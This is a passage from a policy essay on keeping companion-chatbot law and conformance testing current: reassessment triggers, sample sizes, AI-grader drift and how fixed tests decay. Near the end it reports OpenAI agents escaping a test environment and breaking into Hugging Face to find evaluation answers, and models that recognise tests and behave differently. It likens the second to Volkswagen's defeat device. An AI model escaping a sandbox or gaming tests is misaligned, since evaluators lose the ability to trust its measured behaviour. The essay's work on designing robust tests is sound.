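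Schrepel would replace scheduled reviews with triggers. Data would be collected on the law's effects, and legislators would have to revise the law once reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level. A trigger could prompt a revision after a bad model release much sooner than a yearly review could. But the number of reported incidents also depends on how many people use chatbots and how willing they are to complain, so the trigger would also need updating.

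Courts could also do some of the updating. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that judges adapt obsolete statutes as they do old precedents, leaving the legislature free to object. Critics thought this gave judges too much power, and American courts never fully adopted it.

### How long updates have taken

The case for layering assumes that agencies and expert bodies can act faster than legislatures. The recent record on online safety and AI gives only limited support for this. The table includes one update to an existing rule, the Federal Trade Commission's revision of its children's online privacy rule. The other entries are new laws or the first detailed rules under a new law.

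| Measure | Work began | Final text | Companies had to comply | Months from start to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 (statute) | February 2026 | September 2026 | July 2027 (main duties) | 7 |
| New York S9051-B (statute) | January 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 9 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | September 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 (the Act's duties) | 10 |
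| New York's SAFE for Kids rules | June 2024 (act signed) | July 2026 | January 2027 | 25 |
| FTC children's privacy rule | July 2019 | January 2025 | April 2026 (most changes) | 66 |

New York's attorney general took almost three times as long to write rules under the SAFE for Kids Act as the legislature and governor took to turn the chatbot bill into law. The act was signed in June 2024 (Vielkind, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 25, 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, 2026), a gap of 31 months, or nearly twice GPT-5's lifetime.

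California has had a similar delay. Its 2024 social media law, SB 976, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026).

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to agencies. The attorney general had to design an entire system of age checks, which should be much harder than adding one feature to an existing list. The table also leaves out bills that fail, and most bills fail. But the FTC started with a working rule and still took five and a half years to revise it, so the power to update a rule doesn't guarantee quick updates.

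Expert bodies also have a mixed record. The EU's code was about two months late but arrived before the duties it explains began to apply. The standards bodies did worse with the AI Act's harmonized standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline.

Leaving the detail to courts can take even longer. Dickinson notes that federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about what "authorized access" meant in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before the Supreme Court narrowed the law. The Act's general wording lasted, but for much of that time nobody could be sure what it prohibited.

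### Objections to delegating the detail

American courts limit how much lawmaking a legislature can delegate. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to the City Council. An operator could bring a similar challenge if the attorney general added a feature to the chatbot law.

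The attorney general would have a stronger defense than the Board of Health did, because the legislature has already identified simulated companionship and deception as the problem and listed eleven examples. A rule adding a feature similar to those examples would probably be upheld. A rule on an unrelated risk, such as bad investment advice, would be much harder to defend.

Dickinson argues that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, because each company has a lot at stake while each member of the public has only a little. This problem may be worse in technical committees, where members need time and expertise that companies can pay for but parents' groups usually can't.

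Keeping the detail in statute doesn't remove this influence, though. Business groups attacked the definition of sycophancy in California's SB 1119, and the enacted law doesn't contain it. The record shows that they had the legislature's attention, but not that their objections caused the change. An agency can at least publish a draft, take comments from everyone and explain its choices. That safeguard disappears if the agency relies on informal guidance, which Dickinson sees as a common way to avoid the burdens of formal rulemaking. The twenty sample replies from New York's attorney general would be quick to publish because they would skip formal rulemaking, which would also make them less accountable.

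Duties that change often are also hard to plan for. An operator might spend months fixing its chatbot to meet one definition of flattery, and then the definition might change. In New York, the attorney general's office both writes the rules and brings the lawsuits, so a newly elected attorney general could change both the definition and the enforcement policy.

Regular revision dates and a minimum notice period would reduce this problem. A company that replaces its models every few months can presumably cope with a rule that changes once a year, if it knows when the change will happen. The general duty in the statute should also change rarely, so that operators can rely on it when the detailed rules are uncertain.

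### What AI companies did with their own rules

AI developers face a similar choice when they write down how their models should behave, and two of the largest have recently moved toward general principles. On January 22, 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train Claude. The previous version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways.

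In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic reasons that a model must apply broad principles to use good judgment in new situations, and that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It also recognizes that specific rules make behavior more predictable and easier to test, so it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This is close to Kaplow's trade-off, except that the model itself is the "judge" who applies the principles.

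In its constitution, Anthropic worries about an effect that the economic models don't cover. Training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the user, could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. If that is right, developers who train a model to follow a precise legal rule could change far more of its behavior than the rule covers.

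On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But like Anthropic, it kept some firm boundaries.

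Both companies found long lists of specific instructions less useful as their models improved, and they know those models better than any legislature does. But neither document is good evidence about statutes. OpenAI can correct a badly worded principle as soon as it notices the problem, without a vote, a comment period or a lawsuit. It therefore risks little by writing in general terms, and would also have risked little by keeping the detail and revising it often.

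The documents also have different audiences. A developer can train its model on a principle, test how the model interprets it and train again, but a legislature can't train the operators it regulates, some of whom will look for the reading that costs them least. Claude isn't fined for misreading its constitution, but operators need to know in advance what could lead to a $25,000 penalty.

General wording can also suit a company for less admirable reasons, since outsiders find it harder to show that a model has violated "care" than that it has broken a specific promise. The wording may matter less than whether anyone checks the model's behavior. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

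## When an updated model must be assessed again

New York's ban on flattery applies to every reply, even if the operator has just changed the model. A risk assessment describes a chatbot only at the time of the assessment, so a law that requires assessments also needs a test for when the operator must do a new one.

Assessing a chatbot only before its first release would miss later problems. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic came eleven months after the model's release. But assessing every change is unworkable, because operators constantly adjust instructions and filters. If each assessment took two weeks of staff time, an operator that made ten changes a week would need about 20 full-time assessors.

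It would also delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed to finish a full assessment before its Sunday-night fix for the sycophantic update, people would have used the faulty version for longer.

### California's test

From July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must complete a risk assessment under SB 1119 before releasing a "new or substantially modified" companion chatbot. The text on GovBuddy defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes [the chatbot's] functionality or performance".

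The words "other update" extend the test beyond new weights to instructions, filters and memory. The law doesn't define "materially", and an operator often has to test an update to find out whether it changes performance enough to require a full assessment. The law has no exception for emergencies, so even an urgent repair would need an assessment first if it materially changed a chatbot's behavior. Restoring an earlier version should be easier, since the operator would already have assessed it.

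The assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its methods and then take reasonable measures against the risks it found. It must publish a child safety policy, but doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the attorney general. Only public prosecutors can sue over a missing assessment, because a child's right to sue covers other duties, such as the crisis protocol and the list of outputs.

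One assessment may cover "a comparable set of companion chatbots". The operator of an app with 1,000 characters that all use the same model could presumably assess them together. An operator might also argue that a new version is comparable to the old one and needs no separate assessment. That argument seems weak, because the law requires an assessment before each substantial modification, and nobody could have evaluated the new version before it existed.

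An earlier version of the bill, dated June 25, instead required yearly assessments and audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called yearly assessments of a single product feature impracticable and complained that European law had led to a "continuous loop of auditing". Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to protect adults too, recommended auditing every two years. Successive bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators replaced the yearly assessment with one before each new or substantially modified chatbot.

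Under this change, an operator that updates its chatbot often must do more assessments, while one that never updates it may not have to do any. Risks can grow even when the product stays the same, for example if children start using a homework helper as a therapist. The June version would have required each assessment to consider data from actual use, but the enacted version doesn't include this in its list of what an assessment must contain.

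Read literally, the law also requires no assessment of a chatbot released before July 1, 2027 until the operator modifies it. Rapid model turnover helps close this gap, because most operators will soon have to replace their models.

### Which audit section applies

SB 1119 contains two sections numbered 21814, both about audits. The second applies if another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by January 1, 2027; otherwise, the first applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows the bill became law on September 9, 2026. California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1, so the second section should apply.

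Both sections set the same audit schedule. An operator needs an independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public if that is later, and another every two years after that. It also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its risk assessment "shows an increased child safety risk".

The first section would have made the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second drops that requirement and relies on AB 1405 to keep auditors independent. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from reviewing their own work or seeking a job with the client during the audit. Auditors must also report what they couldn't assess and any important gaps in their access.

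These rules apply to registered auditors, but auditors don't have to register until January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first audits. An operator that completes its first audit before then could hire an unregistered auditor. SB 1119 would still require an independent third party, but AB 1405's detailed rules wouldn't apply.

Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits but not from risk assessments. A small companion app that rents its model from OpenAI would be exempt from audits because the threshold applies to the operator's revenue, not the developer's. The exemption probably covers many specialized companion services, including some whose users are especially attached to them.

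### A new version every seven weeks

Suppose a large operator releases a material change every seven weeks. This pace is realistic because OpenAI released a numbered model about every six and a half weeks while New York's bill was pending.

The operator would have to do about seven assessments a year. It would release about 11 versions between July 2027, when the assessment duty begins, and the first audit deadline in January 2029, and then about 15 between one scheduled audit and the next. If each version replaced the last, most would be out of use before the next audit.

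A late audit can still be useful. The auditor has to report whether the operator followed its own policies and how it tested its safeguards, and the operator must keep the necessary documents while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. An auditor could therefore examine all 15 assessments and notice that the operator had ignored the same warning each time. But that audit would not have protected the children who used the third version.

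Illinois's SB 315 requires a different kind of audit at a shorter interval. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have an outside audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that released a new version every seven weeks would release about seven between audits. The law largely tracks California's and New York's frontier model laws, so the audits are unlikely to reveal much about how a companion chatbot treats a teenager.

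### Who decides whether an early audit is due

California's early audit is supposed to catch a dangerous version before the next scheduled audit, but it depends on the operator's own risk assessment. Operators therefore have a reason to overlook risks, because finding an increased risk means paying for an audit and postponing the release, while finding no increase lets them release the new version immediately. Coglianese and Lazer warned of a similar problem with hazard analysis.

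The law also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. Suppose each version endorses children's dangerous plans 3 percent more often than the one before. An operator could dismiss every increase as noise, but after 15 versions the rate would be 56 percent higher. Comparing each version with the last audited one would reveal the trend. It is also unclear whether the operator should compare risks before or after adding safeguards. An operator allowed to count safeguards could avoid an audit by predicting that they will work, even though checking such predictions is a good reason to have an audit.

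An assessment could correctly find no reason for an early audit even if the model had changed for the worse, because a "child safety risk" must be a reasonably foreseeable risk of one of the four harms. For example, a version that praised weak essays more lavishly might violate the clause on flattery without increasing the risk of severe psychological harm.

The law also seems to provide for an early audit only after an operator's first audit, because the provision begins "After an initial child safety audit is performed". An operator that postponed its first audit until the deadline could therefore release all 11 earlier versions without an audit, even if an assessment showed an increased risk.

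Operators have some reasons to be honest. A later auditor can read the old assessments, and a prosecutor can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. If 10,000 children used a version that the operator knew needed an audit, the penalty could in principle reach $150 million. The threat of that penalty is much weaker against an operator that chose easy tests and sincerely believed the results.

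An operator that rents its model may also run out of time to assess a replacement before the provider retires the old one. With a notice period as short as Anthropic's 60 days, the operator would have to choose a replacement, assess it, add safeguards and, if the risk had increased, complete an audit. If the audit took three months, the old model would be gone before the operator could lawfully release its replacement. Operators therefore have a reason to start assessing possible replacements before they receive a retirement notice.

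### Modified systems and models in the EU

The EU AI Act sets a narrower condition for reassessing high-risk systems, such as exam-grading software. Before these systems go on the market, they need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. The company must do a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

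The EU's test depends on legal consequences, while California's depends on how much the product changed. A major upgrade that left an exam grader just as accurate and secure might not count as a substantial modification in the EU, but a small update that made it less accurate for one group of students could. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the company determined in advance and documented in the first assessment.

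The EU's test also relies on companies' judgment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Commission has planned guidance on how to apply the test, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the duties for the listed uses will start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned.

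Most companion chatbots fall outside these rules because companionship isn't on the high-risk list. But a company can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A school could do this by instructing a general assistant to grade final exams, without changing the model's weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses this use of general-purpose systems and the addition of agentic capabilities, which let a system act on a user's behalf.

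The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that its developer trains further as the same model, so the developer's duties continue through each update. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

That threshold is reasonable for deciding who should write technical documentation, but it would be a poor way to decide when to check a model's behavior again. Half-hour training runs reduced sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' small model, which suggests that an operator could increase it with just as little training and remain far below the threshold.

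The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a more useful trigger for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code submits a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further training, new tools, a new way of using the model or a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

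Besides this trigger, the code requires developers to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for cases such as a model that hasn't changed. If a new version came out every seven weeks, no more than about four would pass between updates. But the code covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of whole populations, so a model that became more flattering to teenagers probably wouldn't need a new report.

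### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same difficulty with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every round of retraining required a review, manufacturers might leave outdated software in use. In 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, which describe future changes that a manufacturer may make without another review.

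Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the software, and releasing the update. The protocol includes the results each update must achieve. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

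Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a protected set of test images. Under the plan, the company couldn't release an update that found only 93 percent. Software that also looked for tumors would have a new purpose and need a separate review.

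A chatbot operator could write a similar plan for replacing its model. The plan might permit any replacement that passed specified tests of whether it encourages self-harm, endorses dangerous plans, praises poor work or criticizes good work. A regulator would review one plan instead of 15 versions. The operator would also have to commit to pass marks before seeing the results. In California, by contrast, an operator can run its tests first and then decide whether they show an increased risk.

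But changes to a chatbot are much harder to plan for than changes to a stroke detector. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, which is easier for a stroke detector because it has one task with a correct answer. A new general-purpose model can change thousands of behaviors at once, including some that no test covers. A plan written before April 2025 might have omitted sycophancy, since OpenAI had no launch test for it.

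California also has no agency that approves chatbots before release. The attorney general receives summaries of completed audits. Creating an agency to approve chatbots would take money and expert staff, and a slow one could delay safer models as well as more dangerous ones. California could adopt the most useful part of the FDA's approach more cheaply by requiring operators to record, before testing a new version, which results would count as an increased risk.

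### Four changes to one chatbot

The table shows how these triggers apply to four changes. The EU high-risk column covers products with a listed use, such as grading exams, and the FDA column covers medical devices with an approved plan.

| Change | California SB 1119 | EU high-risk rules | EU code of practice | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Assessment if the change is material | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Developer assesses a new model before release | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests |
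| New system instruction | Assessment if the change is material | Same test as for new weights | Usually no duty if the operator writes it | Outside the plan unless listed |
| Added memory | Assessment very likely | Same test as for new weights | Report update if the developer's risk case no longer holds | Probably outside the plan |
| Silent update by the supplier | Covered if material, but the operator may not know | Same test, with the same problem | Developer must update its report if the change undermines it | Outside the plan unless listed |

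New weights are the easiest change to recognize, but other changes can matter more. In Keough's tests, one short instruction changed Gemini's sycophancy more than a new generation of the model did. California's trigger can cover such an instruction because it depends on an update's effect rather than its size. However, an operator that treats instructions as ordinary text edits may never check whether a new instruction is material.

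Memory changes what a chatbot can do, so adding it should count as a change in functionality. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) also treats memory as part of what brings a general chatbot within SB 1119, so an assistant that gained memory could need its first assessment even if its weights had not changed in years.

Silent updates are the hardest case because SB 1119 requires the assessment before release, and an operator can't assess an update it doesn't know about. If the developer changes a model without changing its name, the operator's chatbot may be substantially modified without the operator knowing. The law's civil penalties apply to negligent and intentional violations, so an operator that had no way of knowing could argue that it owes no penalty. A prosecutor could reply that the operator was negligent because it relied on a model that might change at any time and didn't check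 it.

Medical device rules on purchasing address this problem by requiring manufacturers, where applicable, to have suppliers agree in writing to announce changes before making them. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. SB 1119 imposes no such duty on developers or operators, so a small operator has to negotiate for notice from a much larger company. The operator can also use a dated version that the developer has promised not to change, if one is available, and repeat the same tests regularly to detect unannounced changes.

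## Testing conformance from one version to the next

A conformance test is a repeatable procedure for deciding whether a version meets a requirement. Some requirements are easy to test. For example, testers can tell from a few conversations whether a chatbot reminds users that it is software. Flattery is harder to test because a chatbot may flatter one child and not another, and because two people can disagree about whether a reply is flattering.

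### From a legal sentence to a test

A tester has to add a lot to California's clause on praise. It covers praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so the tester needs a way to measure proportion. One option is to have three teachers grade a set of student essays from 1 to 5 before any chatbot responds to them, then count a reply as a violation if it implies a grade at least two points above the teachers' median. For example, calling an essay brilliant would be a violation if its median grade was 2, but not if it was 5.

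The tester can use the same grades to count replies that are two points too harsh, so a chatbot can't pass by discouraging everyone. But this definition doesn't cover flattery about a child's looks, character or plans, which would need other scenarios and grading rules. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and acknowledge what they leave out.

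In New York, a tester would also have to decide whether deserved praise counts as flattery, because the legislature left that open. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as "overt praise or sycophancy towards the user". A tester using that definition could count honest praise for a good essay against a chatbot, while one using the teachers' grades would not. A court could reject either definition, so passing the test would be evidence of compliance but wouldn't prove it.

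The mix of conversations the tester chooses also affects the result. Suppose 95 percent of teenagers' conversations with a chatbot are about homework, with a violation rate of 3 percent, and 5 percent are about personal troubles, with a violation rate of 20 percent. The overall rate is 3.85 percent, but a tester who wrote equal numbers of both kinds would measure 11.5 percent. Oversampling the riskier kind is sensible, but the tester should report the two rates separately or weight them to match real use.

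Real conversations are the best guide to that mix. SB 1119 limits what operators may do with children's personal information, but the text on GovBuddy allows uses necessary to protect users' safety or comply with the law. So an operator could probably use real conversations to design its test. Outsiders usually can't see those conversations, so they write opening messages and have another model play the user.

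Kirgis and colleagues ran simulated conversations based on 14 scenarios involving conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience. An open model called Kimi K2 played a trusting "seeker" for 20 turns. Simulated users can behave strangely, though. One reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while continuing to chat with GPT-5, which responded as if this were normal.

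Two model versions with similar averages can behave differently over a long conversation. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated users to outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation continued. A five-turn test would have made GPT-4o look better, although a user whose delusion is growing probably needs the later referrals more. Even 20 turns is short compared with many real conversations, and these tests did not include memory from earlier sessions.

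### Testing the product people use

Most researchers test models through an API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether this gives the same results as testing in ChatGPT itself. Research assistants copied messages into ChatGPT by hand for half of the 56 conversations. The other half went through API models that OpenAI offered for evaluating ChatGPT's behavior.

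GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, where it also referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, ChatGPT performed worse than the API, though the difference was smaller. Testers therefore can't estimate how a model will behave in ChatGPT by adjusting its API results by a fixed amount.

The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, the creator of the Spiral-Bench test had run the same 14 scenarios on GPT-5 and found about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated them in October on a model with the same name, protective behavior was more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a difference in test procedure is a less likely explanation. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per model, but the reversal is large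 enough to take seriously.

A conformance test should use the deployed product, with its filters, memory and standing instructions, through an account set to a child's age. The tester should record the date, the model's name and all of those settings. NAAIMES warns that different companies can serve the same model with different capabilities, and that replies vary even with the temperature set to zero. The tester should therefore run each scenario more than once.

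### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations with each of two versions. The old version breaks the rule in 4 percent of them and the new one in 6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is

*0.02 ± 1.96 · √(0.04 · 0.96/1000 + 0.06 · 0.94/1000)*

which runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. The new version is probably worse, but the increase could be trivial or could nearly double the rate.

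A smaller test would be even less precise. With 100 conversations per version, if violations rise from 4 to 8, the confidence interval for the change in the violation rate runs from about −2.6 to 10.6 percentage points. An operator could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant increase, even though the measured rate had doubled. If a law requires action only when a test finds a statistically significant increase, operators have a reason to run small tests.

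A regulator can remove that incentive by making the operator show that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If both versions have the same true violation rate *p*, the number of conversations needed for each version is about

*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / d²*

where *d* is the margin. The value 1.645 limits to 5 percent the chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin. The value 0.842 gives an equally good version an 80 percent chance of passing. With a true rate of 4 percent, the formula gives these sample sizes.

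| Largest increase allowed | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 1,190 |
| 1 point | About 4,750 |
| 0.5 points | About 19,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of conversations required. An equally good version would fail the test one time in five, so an operator that released seven versions a year would expect one or two false alarms. Running more conversations could reduce that number. The operator should compare each new version with the same reference version, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

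These sample sizes assume that the conversations are independent. If a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, many of the 1,000 results will resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same scenario, the 1,000 results contain about as much information as 208 independent conversations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's score on a fixed test from its likely performance on all similar items. A regulator usually cares about the likely performance, and adding new scenarios improves that estimate more than repeating old ones.

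Absolute bans are the hardest requirements to test. If a tester finds no violations in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100,000 conversations a day with teenagers would break the rule about 300 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a violation.

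For a ban like New York's, random sampling can estimate how often a chatbot breaks the rule but can't show that it never does. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, a practice called red teaming. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 public competitions in which people tried to break AI models, producing 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. One successful attempt proves a violation is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter one.

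### When the grader changes

If a person needed five minutes to read each conversation, grading 4,750 from each of two versions would take almost 800 hours, so testers often use a language model instead. Human grading is also imperfect. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the correlation between two human graders was only 0.41, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other.

Suppose an AI grader catches a share *s* of real violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable conversations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true violation rate, *θ*, and the rate the grader reports:

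*reported rate = s · θ + f · (1 − θ)*

The following example uses two graders on the same chatbot.

| Grader | Violations caught | False alarms | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 2% | 4% | 5.5% |
| New | 90% | 5% | 4% | 8.4% |

The chatbot hasn't changed, but its reported violation rate has risen by half. With 1,000 conversations per grader, the difference would be statistically significant. False alarms raise the rate this much because acceptable conversations outnumber violations 24 to 1.

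If the tester knows both error rates, it can recover the true rate:

*θ = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)*

For the new grader, this gives (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 4 percent. Using the old grader's false-alarm rate by mistake would give 7.3 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when the model under test changes, the tester can reuse a grader's error rates only if the grader makes mistakes as often on the new model's replies as on the old model's. A new model might flatter more subtly, so that the grader catches only 60 percent of violations instead of 90.

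Measuring the error rates requires many conversations labeled by people. If the grader wrongly flags 4 of 200 acceptable conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the tester couldn't reliably distinguish the two graders in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval and a way to divide up the labeling work that makes the interval narrower.

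Graders' verdicts can change substantially between versions, although the evidence comes from tasks other than detecting flattery. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for Gemini from the earlier version to the later one. Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most.

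Newer graders aren't always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared successive versions of three open models as reviewers of research proposals, and the new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new version of Mistral also gave higher scores on average, but it gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the top-ranked group changed. A tester who adjusted only for the change in average would have missed both problems.

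A grader can also change while its model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a silent change by keeping the grading model and giving it stricter instructions, such as choosing the lower of two scores when in doubt. An operator looking only at the reported rate couldn't tell this change from the chatbot getting worse.

The simplest defense is to save a set of conversations with human labels and have the grader rescore them at regular intervals. The saved text doesn't change, so a consistent shift in the scores must come from the grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this on essay grading, where one upgrade moved scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. Rescoring just 20 essays detected four of five shifts. Checking binary judgments about a rare violation would require a larger set with many violations.

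Testers should also keep using the same grader version for as long as they can. It will eventually become unavailable, as one of the graders in that essay study did before the researchers had finished. Running the old and new graders on the same conversations while the old one is still available lets testers convert between their results.

The most dangerous grader may be one that reports almost nothing, because an operator could mistake missed violations for a safe chatbot. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a commercial chatbot that handled transactions. If a grader caught 20 percent of violations and found none in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for a perfect grader.

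### How fixed tests decay

Even with a perfect grader, a fixed test becomes less useful over time. One reason is saturation, when most models do so well that the test no longer distinguishes them. Saturation makes a capability test useless for ranking models, but it isn't necessarily bad for a conformance test. If every chatbot passes, operators may be obeying the law, but the tester needs evidence from outside the test to know whether they are.

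Another reason is that published test questions end up in training data, sometimes by accident, and models learn them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that recent Claude models could name papers' first authors from the titles alone, so a test using those papers might partly measure memory.

Models may also look for the answers while they are taking a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A chatbot that only writes replies couldn't do this, but many assistants can now search the web and run programs.

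A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test, as Anthropic has had to consider with recent versions of Claude. NAAIMES recommends reporting any sign that a model suspects a test, and notes that a model may recognize one without mentioning it. Artificial cues make recognition easier. For example, a test prompt might have a 15-year-old describe a problem in three tidy paragraphs and then ask for the chatbot's honest opinion, which real 15-year-olds rarely do.

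### What regulators learned from Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software was what regulators call a defeat device. It detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during them.

Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on public roads. In 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The researchers weren't looking for cheating and had no access to the company's software, but they found the excess emissions because they measured the cars under conditions the software didn't treat as a test.

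In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would also test cars under conditions drivers might meet in normal use, without saying in advance what those would be. The EU began requiring new models to pass an on-road test in 2017. Both kept the laboratory test, since road conditions vary too much for precise comparisons between cars.

A chatbot regulator could combine the two in the same way. It would use a fixed set of conversations as the laboratory test, to compare versions, and unannounced conversations through ordinary accounts as the road test. If a chatbot broke the rule in 1 percent of the fixed conversations but 6 percent of the unannounced ones, the regulator would have reason to investigate.

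It would also need to decide how large a gap to tolerate, because the two sets of conversations differ. In road tests, the EU initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and it later lowered that multiple. A large allowance can make sense while a test is new, but it also lets companies keep some of the gap the test was meant to close.

### Keeping a test useful

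Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train on them. Gray Swan doesn't publish its benchmark items, and in July 2026 NIST announced a program that tests volunteers' models on data the developers can't see. The program begins with image analysis, but the same arrangement could work for chatbots.

Test questions become less secret each time somebody uses them. When a tester sends 1,000 questions to a company's chatbot, they reach the company's servers, where staff could find them. Contracts can forbid staff from looking, but regularly replacing some of the questions is safer. Secrecy also makes a failed test hard to challenge. The tester could publish questions after retiring them, so that operators could check whether the old test was fair.

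New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Educational testing companies deal with this by repeating some questions, called anchor items, from one test to the next. Suppose an old version breaks the rule in 4 percent of last year's conversations and a new version breaks it in 6 percent of this year's. If both versions break it 4 percent of the time on the 500 scenarios that appear in both tests, the new questions are probably harder and the model may be no worse.

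That conclusion would still be uncertain. If the results were independent, the difference on 500 shared scenarios would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, larger than the difference the tester is trying to explain. A test therefore needs many anchor items, and they need the most protection because they stay in use the longest.

After a developer retires a model, testers can no longer ask it new questions, but they can have a new grader score conversations they saved. A regulator that saves several thousand conversations with each major version could still compare old models, graders and definitions of flattery years later.

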